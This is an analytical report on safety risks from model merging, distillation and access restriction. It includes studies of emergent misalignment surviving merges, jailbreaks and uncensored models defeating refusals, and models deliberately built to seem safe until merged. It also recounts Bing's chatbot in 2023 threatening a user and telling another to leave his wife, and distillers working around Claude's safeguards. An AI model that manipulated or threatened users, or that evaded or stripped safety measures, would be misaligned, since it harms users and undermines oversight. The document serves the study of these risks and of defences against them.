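| 0.1 | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 62% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 37% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 10% | 5% |

At equal shares, almost none of the broad misalignment was left. The merged models behaved better than the formula predicts, which a builder might welcome, but the harm that the adapter had learned directly lasted longer. At a share of 0.4, the Qwen model kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its harmful behaviour on medical questions. Across 28 combinations of adapter and mixing weight, significantly more of the directly trained harm than of the broad misalignment remained in 22, and significantly less in none.

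Suppose the unmerged model gives harmful answers to 30% of general questions and 60% of medical ones. At those retention rates, the merged model would give them to 3% of general questions and 22% of medical ones. A tester who asked 50 general questions would expect one or two harmful answers and might dismiss them. The usual tests for emergent misalignment use general questions, so they could miss most of the remaining harm. A builder who knows what data each parent model was trained on can add questions from those fields, which is another reason to keep records of training data.

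Asking a model about itself may not help predict how it will behave. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six narrow kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers but described themselves as aligned AI systems.

Zhou and Rodolà think the trained behaviour lasts longer because the adapter stores it more redundantly. When they deleted a random 40% of the changes in the Qwen adapters, the models kept about 30% of their trained behaviour but never more than about 10% of their broad misalignment. Keeping only the largest quarter of the changes preserved most of both, while a random quarter preserved neither.

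How quickly either harm fades depends heavily on the details of the merge. With a random adapter as the partner and the same mixing weight, the medical version of Qwen kept 38% of its broad misalignment and the financial version kept 87%. TIES weakened both kinds of harm more than plain averaging did. When the researchers stopped matching the sizes of the adapters' changes, one well-behaved partner removed both kinds of harm at a share of only 0.1. A builder therefore can't apply a figure from one merge to another, even if both use the same base model.

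All these experiments merged adapters, so whole-model merges may behave differently. Zhou and Rodolà also relied on a language model to score the answers, although a person who rated 62 of them agreed with it on 90%.

### An ability that merging could not create

Zhou and Rodolà also looked for the opposite effect, in which a merge gains an ability that its parents lack. They used adapters called activation oracles, which let a model answer questions about another model's activations. One parent adapter had been trained to classify activations, and the other to answer questions about the instructions behind them. A third adapter had been trained on both tasks together. They tested all three on finding a secret word that another model had learned to conceal, a task none of the adapters had been trained on.

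On Qwen3 8B, the jointly trained adapter found the word 23.7% of the time, while neither parent adapter scored above 9.5%. Merging the two parents by several methods gave scores between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge did much better on the classification task, keeping 84% of the jointly trained adapter's ability.

The reason is partly geometric. However a builder weights two task vectors, adding them can only produce

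α × (first task vector) + β × (second task vector)

If the parents' task vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and joint training produces (3, 1, 4), the closest merge is (3, 1, 0), because no choice of α and β can produce the 4 in the third position. This merge captures 10/26, or 38%, of the jointly trained vector's squared length. For the real adapters, the figure was 37%. When the researchers gradually added the missing part to the closest merge of the real adapters, its score rose steadily from 9.7% to 23.7%. The missing part alone scored zero.

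This result is fairly reassuring about the risk of surprises from merging. Both parents were poor at finding the secret word, and so were their merges, as tests of the parents would suggest. The surprising ability came from training on both tasks together. The joined-layer system that Bansal and colleagues built also gained its new ability from training, on examples that required both of its models. Tests of the parts therefore probably predict the combined system's behaviour less well when a builder trains the combination than when the builder only averages weights. However, two experiments on small models are not much evidence for a general rule.

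### Fixed questions and determined attackers

Many tests of merged models put a fixed list of harmful requests to the model and count how often it complies. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these counts predict how a model will behave when someone tries to get past its refusals. Its benchmark, SkillSafe-Bench, covers 120 merges, made with four merging methods at five strengths. Each merge starts with one of three base models (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B) and adds either mathematical skill or the changes from an "uncensored" model that had lost its refusals.

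The researchers gave each merged model 400 harmful requests in fixed wording. They then tried jailbreaks on selected merges, using 50 of the same requests. They counted an answer as harmful only if two separate judging models both classified it as harmful.

Before merging, Qwen gave harmful answers to 20% of the fixed requests and Llama to 17%. Adding mathematics at medium strength reduced this to 10% for Qwen and 8% for Llama, although most of the improvement came from the way the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. These similar results would not show a builder that Qwen's merges were more vulnerable to some attacks. Under one type of attack, Qwen's mathematics merges gave harmful answers 66% to 76% of the time, compared with 22% to 24% for Llama's. Two other types of attack also worked better against Qwen. Mistral complied with nearly half of the fixed requests even before merging,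 and the attack the researchers tried on it made little further difference.

The researchers extended the comparison to three more base models. The table shows the share of harmful requests that four of the models answered before and after the researchers added mathematics.

| Model | Unmerged, fixed wording | Unmerged, under attack | Merged, fixed wording | Merged, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
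| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 76% | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8% | 54% | 14% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 64% | 2% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 16% | 14% | 14% |

Attackers could get harmful answers from Gemma most of the time, even though it looked the safest of all the models in the fixed test. The merge didn't cause this, because the unmerged Gemma was just as vulnerable. The larger Qwen model did get worse after merging, but the difference was eight answers in a test of only 50 requests.

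Tests of the parts can predict much of the combined system's behaviour here, provided they include attacks on the base model as well as fixed questions. The prediction fails if the added part is harmful. Phi-4-mini resisted the attack before merging, but gave harmful answers 72% of the time once the uncensored model's changes were merged in.

The four merging methods gave similar results in SkillSafe-Bench, whereas the choice of method mattered a lot in Zhou and Rodolà's experiments. This is probably because each merge in SkillSafe-Bench added a single skill to a base model, so TIES had no conflicting changes to resolve.

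#### A repair and its blind spots

Ma and colleagues also propose a repair called SubSafe-Merge. It compares the base model with a version that has lost its refusals and treats the main directions of the difference as the ones that matter for safety. Before merging, it removes those directions from the task vector:

merged weights = base weights + λ × (task vector − the part of it in the safety directions)

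This method requires no harmful examples and no training. The researchers tested it on merges with uncensored models, whose refusals had been removed by the same procedure the researchers used to find the safety directions. The share of harmful answers to a fixed set of requests fell from 46% to 18% for the Qwen merge and from 31% to 18% for the Llama merge, with mathematical ability almost unchanged. SafeMERGE, the earlier layer-by-layer repair, gave much the same results in a direct comparison on Qwen.

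The repair can remove only damage that lies in the safety directions. Another uncensored Qwen model had lost its refusals through further training, and almost none of its changes were in those directions. A merge with that model gave harmful answers to 47% of fixed requests before the repair and 45% after. The repair also can't fix a weakness that the base model already had. It reduced the Mistral merge's failure rate from 59% to 48% in the fixed test, but only from 68% to 66% under attack.

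Low overlap between a parent model's task vector and the safety directions is no evidence that the parent is safe, though high overlap is a good reason for suspicion. Builders therefore can't rely on this measure to reject dangerous parents without running them. Ma and colleagues tested it on six public models derived from Qwen and described as uncensored. Five gave harmful answers to between 42% and 68% of a fixed set of requests. Of these five, one had nearly all its changes in the safety directions, two had about 30% there, and two had almost none, like an ordinary mathematics or medical model.

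### When refusal survives and judgement does not

Merging two models that are both meant to be safe can lose something important. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, one to rate the harmfulness of medical requests from 0 to 3 and the other to refuse jailbreaks. They trained all the weights, so their study covers the whole-model merging that Zhou and Rodolà left out. They then merged the two versions in equal shares. The table compares three of the merges with the proportional guess.

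| Model | Correct harm ratings | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating version | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal version | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Proportional guess | 38.9% | 44.4% | 86.9% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

A fourth method, SLERP, gave nearly the same results as the plain average. It scored 12.9% on harm ratings, the best of the merges, but random guessing among four ratings would score about 25%. The merges probably did worse than chance because they often refused the request instead of rating it.

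The merged model kept almost all of the refusal version's resistance to jailbreaks, but it could no longer distinguish a slightly risky medical question from a very dangerous one, and it refused about a fifth to a quarter of harmless requests. A builder who tested only for jailbreak resistance would have missed both problems. A hospital that wanted the model to sort incoming questions by risk would have lost that ability.

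Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result to the size of the changes. The refusal version was trained on about 262,000 examples and the rating version on about 9,000, and the refusal version's changes were four to five times as large in each layer. The two sets of changes were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they weren't cancelling out. The size difference explains the TIES result well, because TIES keeps the larger change wherever the two disagree. It explains the plain average less well, because averaging halves both sets of changes. Refusal must also still work when its changes are halved, while rating does not.

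The researchers then retrained the refusal version on only 9,000 examples. Merges made with three of the methods still got at most 10.5% of the harm ratings right. Combining DARE and TIES raised this to 20.0%, but the refusal rate fell to 29.2%. Balancing the data changed which ability was weakened, but no merge had both. The study used one very small model and merged the versions only in equal shares, so unequal shares might have preserved more of each ability.

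### What builders can work out in advance

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Behaviors*, reviewed more than 150 papers on merging, distillation and related methods and found that builders usually learn how good a combination of models is only after making and testing it. There are theories for special cases, such as averaging models that share a starting point, but no theory covers all the methods.

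Cai and colleagues also warn about average scores. Suppose one merge scores 95% in mathematics and 35% in law, while another scores 65% in both. They have the same average, but the first is useless to a lawyer. A better report gives each ability separately, as a share of what the source model could do:

share kept = merged model's score / source model's score

If the law specialist scored 70%, the first merge kept half of its score and the second kept 93%. Cai and colleagues also want reports to state the largest loss on any single task.

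Emergent misalignment can be partly predicted. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on each test question before fine-tuning the model on narrow bad data, then used them to predict how harmless its answers to each question would be afterwards. The predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in harmlessness between questions. Such predictions might help testers choose the questions most likely to expose a problem, but they are much too weak to replace the test.

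Testing the parts separately is least reliable when someone wants the tests to mislead. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that people can deliberately build models that seem safe on their own but become unsafe when merged.

### GPT-4 inside Bing

A developer who puts a model into a product through a harness, rather than averaging its weights with another model's, needs to know whether tests of the model show how it will behave with the product's instructions, tools and users. The best-known early example of a product surprising its makers is Microsoft's Bing search engine in February 2023.

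On 7 February, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a new Bing with a chatbot that ran on a new OpenAI model Microsoft had customised for search. Five weeks later, when OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been using an early version of it. Microsoft's software turned a user's message into search queries and passed the results to the model, which wrote an answer with links to its sources. Hidden instructions set the chatbot's rules and tone and included its internal code name, Sydney.

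Within days, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot was hostile or strangely emotional. It insisted to one user that the year was still 2022 and became abusive when he disagreed. It told a student who had published its hidden instructions that he was a threat. In a conversation of about two hours, it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose had deliberately steered the conversation towards the chatbot's supposed hidden desires, so this was not a typical search.

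Microsoft responded on 15 February that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes adopted the tone of the user's messages. Two days later, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day. It raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 per day on 21 February, and loosened them further over the following months. In March, it let users choose between more creative and more precise answers.

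A turn limit changes the harness but not the model's weights. Microsoft chose one because it believed long conversations were part of the problem, and many of the strangest published replies did come late in long exchanges. But length can't be the whole explanation, because people have had many long conversations with other chatbots without getting replies like the one that told a user to leave his wife.

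The other proposed causes remain conjecture. Some observers suspected that Microsoft had used a version of GPT-4 with less of the training that had made ChatGPT polite. Others blamed the hidden instructions, or search results that brought news stories about the chatbot's own outbursts into the conversation. GPT-4 seemed much calmer when it reached ChatGPT in March, which suggests that the problem didn't come from the base model alone. But the two products may have differed in the version of the model, its further training, its instructions and its access to search, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

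Short searches rarely produced the behaviour, and Microsoft's tests before the launch didn't prepare the company for it. Microsoft said afterwards that its internal testing would not typically include such long and intricate conversations, and that it had opened the preview partly to find unusual uses. Testing GPT-4 on its own for longer might not have revealed the behaviour either, if the instructions or the search results caused it.

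An experiment could have separated these causes by replaying the same long conversations while changing one part of the system at a time. ARC Prize did something similar when it ran GPT-6 Astra on the same games in two harnesses. To do this with Bing, a tester would have needed the early version of GPT-4, Microsoft's instructions and a way to switch off the search results. Outsiders had none of these, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI is known to have published such an experiment.

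## Whether restricting access stops the ability from spreading

As long as a model's weights stay private, nobody outside the company can merge it with another model, join its layers to another model's, or retrain it until it stops refusing requests. People have made several "uncensored" versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, whose weights are public, but they can't do this to Claude Fable.

Keeping a model's weights private doesn't prevent distillation, because a customer can still train a student model on its answers. If the customer then publishes the student, anyone can merge it with another model or remove its refusals. Other people might steal the original weights, or develop the same ability without copying anyone. Restricting access can therefore delay the spread of an ability but probably can't stop it, and the delay is useful only if it gives somebody time to prepare.

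### Theft and independent discovery

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole ability at once and can alter the model freely. RAND's *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024) introduces the American research institute's study of how developers can protect their weights. Attackers have dozens of methods, including tricking employees, and only one has to work. The size of the files helps defenders a little, because copying them takes time. A trillion weights stored at half a byte each take up 500 gigabytes, and copying that much at 10 megabytes per second takes about 14 hours, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

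Sharing weights with selected outsiders adds to the risk. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and someone posted them online within about a week. A government or company that stole weights would have good reason to keep them to itself, so a theft might never show up as a new open model.

Independent discovery is harder to prevent, because nobody has to break a rule. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes how the cost of reproducing an ability falls after someone demonstrates it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. If reproducing an ability costs $100 million at first and the cost halves every year, an organisation willing to pay $15 million for it would have reason to try after three years, when the cost has fallen to $12.5 million. More organisations reach this point each year, so keeping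 the ability within a small group means stopping more and more of them.

### Anthropic's three accounts of distillation

Most of the detailed public evidence on distillation campaigns comes from Anthropic, which has published three accounts in 2026.

#### February: 16 million exchanges

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies concentrated on Claude's strongest abilities, including coding, step-by-step reasoning and the use of software tools.

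DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria. A developer can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, so a student model can benefit from Claude's judgement without training on any text Claude wrote.

Distillers can start copying a new model almost as soon as it goes on sale. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

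Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account details and, in some cases, information from other firms. Outsiders can't check this without Anthropic's records, and the company has an interest in the outcome. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI. Anthropic argues that people who don't know about distillation wrongly take fast Chinese progress as proof that these restrictions fail. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek a year earlier, which makes the general pattern more believable but doesn't confirm Anthropic's numbers.

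#### September: nearly 200 million exchanges

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese developers and gave figures for five, which total about 190 million exchanges.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Transcripts of Claude's reasoning, mainly on software engineering and long tasks for agents |
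| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning transcripts, and Claude's answers to Moonshot's own customers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning transcripts, and Claude's answers to DeepSeek's own customers |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning transcripts, and help with grading and cleaning training data |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Improved versions of its users' coding sessions, and grades |

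The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to how fast each company was working. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but it averaged more than 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with about 250,000 for Moonshot. Better detection could also explain part of the rise since February.

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is fewer than 860 a day per account on average, so Shevlane's proposed quota on each user's queries would have had to be quite strict to stop it. Anthropic says the transcripts helped train three versions of Qwen, but doesn't say how much they improved the models.

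Moonshot had denied in July that Kimi K3 was a distilled copy. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's later account of its campaign.

Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. It also describes Zhipu trying to copy Fable's cyber ability and giving up because Fable's safeguards made the attempts less productive. Both observations support restricting access. But Zhipu's staff then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged that those models' safeguards were weaker. They mainly used Opus 4.6 to grade the other model's answers. Nobody outside Zhipu knows how much this contributed to GLM-5.3's high cyber scores, but one developer's restrictions clearly do less to stop an ability from spreading if a competitor sells a similar ability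 with fewer restrictions.

#### The claim about missing safeguards

In February Anthropic said that distilled models were unlikely to retain safeguards, and by September it claimed that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" when an unauthorised developer distils it. The later claim is too strong for refusals, since the students that König and colleagues trained on a safe teacher's answers mostly kept their refusals. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading developers, is more careful in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which warns that people can copy abilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures".

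Anthropic also says its own research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity even if the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability carries over. If this is right, blocking questions about exploits protects less than it seems to, since someone distilling the model could gain much of what they wanted from answers about ordinary programming. Anthropic gives no figures for this result, and it needs independent testing.

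#### October: a cut of 90 to 99%

In October, Anthropic reported that new defences had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract from Claude by 90 to 99% (Reuters, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). Reasoning is the text Claude writes before an answer, and it is especially good training material because it shows how the model broke a problem down and corrected its mistakes.

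KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes three layers of defence. Anthropic limits where a record of Claude's reasoning can go, so that a different account or conversation can't easily use it. Classifiers screen for requests meant to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. Anthropic also looks for patterns across many accounts, such as similar wording and shared payment methods, and sometimes bans a network within two hours of a campaign starting.

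The defences have drawbacks. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Some developers had to change their products to fit the new limits, and since 24 September the company has charged for some requests it blocks. It puts the classifiers' false-positive rate below 0.1%, which could still mean nearly 1,000 wrongly flagged requests per million legitimate ones.

KultureGeek points out that Anthropic measured the cut on its own service, so the figure can't show whether distillers gave up or went to another provider. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will withstand new techniques. Counting reasoning tokens also misses some of what distillers want, such as grades. A grade may be only a few tokens long, so a developer could get thousands of useful ones from Claude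 without noticeably changing the count.

Defences that block most exchanges could still let many through. If Alibaba had collected only a hundredth of its 151 million exchanges, it would still have had 1.5 million, nearly twice the roughly 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. The comparison is rough because exchanges aren't the same as reasoning tokens and DeepSeek could read all of its own teacher's reasoning, so it doesn't prove that the defences leave distillers with enough. But Anthropic says that distillation can produce significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

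The cut would be more effective against a developer who needs the larger amount. What used to take two weeks to collect would take 20 weeks at a tenth of the old rate and nearly four years at a hundredth, by which time the model would be out of date.

### Whether defences deter distillers

RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (September 2026) argues that technical defences alone are unlikely to change the incentives for distillation, even if they significantly raise its cost or reduce the quality of the student model. It concludes that governments might need broader policy tools.

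Suppose a company could develop an ability itself for $100 million or distil it for $5 million. Defences that make distillation ten times as expensive raise its cost to $50 million, which is still cheaper, but a hundredfold increase raises it to $500 million, and the company should then do its own research. Anthropic's range of 10 to 100 therefore covers both outcomes, assuming costs rise as fast as the data shrinks. A company that couldn't develop the ability at any price might keep distilling in either case, and might accept a mediocre copy over nothing.

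RAND is probably right about incentives, and Zhipu's switch to less protected models fits its argument. But defences can still stop distillers who lack the skill to get past them, even if the incentive to distil remains. Distillers can turn to other developers' models, so the defences would do more if every leading developer had them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information on distillation this spring, according to *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that Anthropic wants cloud companies to cooperate too.

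In testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026) recommended measures, such as sharing intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse, that also help against threats other than distillation. This is sensible because a system that finds networks of false accounts can catch criminals as well as distillers. She also warned companies not to use worries about intellectual property as an excuse for withholding information about risks. Preventing distillation can conflict with sharing that information, since a developer that hides its model's reasoning from distillers also hides it from outside researchers looking for signs of dangerous behaviour.

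### Where export controls can still act

Export controls let governments require companies to get a licence before supplying certain foreign customers. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that these controls can still work once weights are public, but only "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is something a user must still get from a supplier that the government can regulate.

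Access to a company's servers can be restricted, as the June order on Fable and Mythos showed, but nobody needs Moonshot's servers to run Kimi K3.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights still needs chips to run it. A trillion-weight model that takes up 500 gigabytes needs at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Controls on chips could stop a country from running thousands of copies of such a model, but they would do little to stop a gang from running one copy on a rented server. They would not stop anyone from running a model with 8 billion weights, which fits on a laptop.

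Anthropic says that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, but how much computing it needs depends on the scale. Training on a million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each means processing 10 billion tokens, which takes about 1/1,500 of the computing needed to train the same model on 15 trillion tokens of general text. Training on all 151 million of Alibaba's exchanges at that length would take about a tenth. Chip controls can therefore hinder the largest campaigns, but they limit smaller ones mainly by making it hard to train a good base model, and a developer can avoid that problem by downloading one.

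Controls on one route also encourage people to use the others. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, China has tried to overcome limits on chips by smuggling them, renting hardware abroad and making its own, as well as through industrial espionage and distillation. Chip controls still seem to matter. DeepSeek's chief executive named them as his company's main problem, ahead of money, according to ARI, an American advocacy group. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to decide who leads in AI when people all over the world are improving open models.

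### Bills, sanctions and talks

American law had no obvious remedy for mass distillation when the accusations began. 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026) explains that prosecutors have trouble using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against people abroad, and that a company suing over trade secrets would have to link the outputs taken to a rival model's abilities.

LawAI, a legal research institute, also doubted that trade-secret law applies, because distillers get the same kind of answers as any customer. It said the case would be different if distillers obtained a model's full private reasoning, but that there was no evidence they had. LawAI wrote this before Anthropic's September report, which alleges that they did. If Anthropic can prove this, its legal position may be stronger than LawAI thought.

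Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would instead use sanctions. The government would identify organisations in China and Russia that improperly copy American models, and consider penalising them through emergency economic powers or the Commerce Department's Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, explains that the Secretary of State would assess which organisations were involved and a committee of officials would vote on whether to list them.

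何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports criticism that the bill relies too heavily on whether somebody broke a company's terms of service. Companies write these terms and can change them at any time, so they could in effect decide what the government punishes. The critics would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic copying. They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each organisation it names, and to protect open-source development and safety research. These changes would improve the bill, since the main evidence so far comes from companies that compete with the accused.

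The bill does not appear to have become law by December 2026. 虎嗅网 reported on 10 July that the House of Representatives had passed it, but almost three weeks later 何 reported only that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it without objection. 何's account is probably correct. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

A separate, milder bipartisan bill, introduced in October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write guidance on defending against distillation, according to Johnson (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank memo, had suggested that the agency develop minimum standards for defences across the industry. Common standards would address the problem of distillers moving to the least protected model, if companies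 followed them.

The government doesn't need a new law to put companies on the Entity List. In April, the House committee on China called on the Commerce Department to evaluate DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the list. In November, Hansen still treated sanctions on the accused developers as something for the government to pursue, so it had apparently not imposed them by then.

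A listing would do little to block distillation directly. Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude in China, but distillers use false names, and Hansen admits that they could get round the sanctions by opening new accounts. However, a listed company could lose other American supplies, and foreign partners might not want to deal with it. This might deter Alibaba, which has a large international business, more than a small developer that sells mostly at home.

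After a September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with a further exchange due by November, according to Axios. Uren reports that Beijing was considering its own export limits on Chinese AI, including open-weight models, which would reduce the supply of downloadable models whatever Washington did.

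### What defenders could do in four to seven months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK's AISI puts the gap at four to seven months for cyber ability. If defenders get a restricted model when it first appears, they have roughly that long before an attacker can download a model as good.

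Suppose a software company uses the restricted model to check its code and finds 100 serious flaws in two weeks. Its engineers then fix ten a week, so they release the last fix at the end of week 12. Suppose also that every four weeks, half of the customers who still lack a fix install it. After 17 weeks, or about four months, 42% of customers still lack the last fix. After 30 weeks, or about seven months, only 4% do. Three extra months would therefore protect most of the customers who were still exposed. The company could also reduce the risk by fixing the worst flaws first, since only about 9% of customers would still lack a fix released in week 3 after 17 weeks.

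Releasing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic describes criminals who race to exploit newly fixed flaws before people install the updates, and these criminals may not need the most powerful model. Some equipment, such as hospital machines and factory controllers, may go for years without an update, so a few months of restricted access would make little difference to it.

Giving a few defenders access can help many other people. Anthropic has extended Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. If these organisations maintain widely used software, their fixes can protect millions of people who never use Mythos. A small company's own code doesn't get this protection unless the company finds a supplier with access.

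Biology is much less favourable to defenders because, as Amodei argued, a defence against an engineered virus could take years. Four months might be enough to add a new danger to the lists that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders, but not to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

If the lag before an ability spreads stays steady, restricting each new model gives defenders a new head start, so restriction can be worth repeating even if every ability eventually spreads. This works best when defenders can fix the flaws one model finds before the next model arrives. If they are still installing those fixes when a stronger model finds more flaws, their work piles up even though the lag hasn't changed.

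### Why the lag doesn't measure the effect of restriction

The observed lag shows how far behind open models are with the present restrictions in place, but not how much of that lag the restrictions cause. If open models are four months behind, the restrictions may have added three months to a lag that would otherwise have been one month, or they may have added nothing because the models would have been four months behind anyway.

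The answer also depends on what the alternative would have been. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on the day it released the model, open-weight models would not have lagged behind Fable at all. Compared with that, keeping the weights private delays open-weight models by about the whole observed lag, and perhaps by more, because other developers would have used Fable to build their next models. If Anthropic had kept the weights private but done nothing about distillation, the lag would probably have been between zero and four months, but nobody knows where in that range. If a company could block distillation completely, the lag might be longer than it is now.

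Chip controls also influence the lag, but ARI cites Lennart Heim of RAND, who pointed out that their impact would not be immediate. Today's lag may therefore partly reflect chips that Chinese companies bought before the controls tightened.

AISI estimates that the lag in cyber ability shrank between 2025 and the middle of 2026, while American companies were adding restrictions. We can't tell from this whether the restrictions helped, failed or made things worse, because distillation campaigns may have grown over the same period and Chinese developers were improving their own methods. The lag might have shrunk further without the restrictions. The estimates also predate the defences that Anthropic described in October, so we can't use them to judge whether cutting off most of Claude's reasoning has slowed anyone down.

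Comparing release dates can also understate the lag, because companies often test a new model internally for weeks or months before they sell it. An open model released four months after a closed one may come six months after the closed model's developer first had the ability. Vetted defenders could use some of that extra time if developers gave them access before the public launch.
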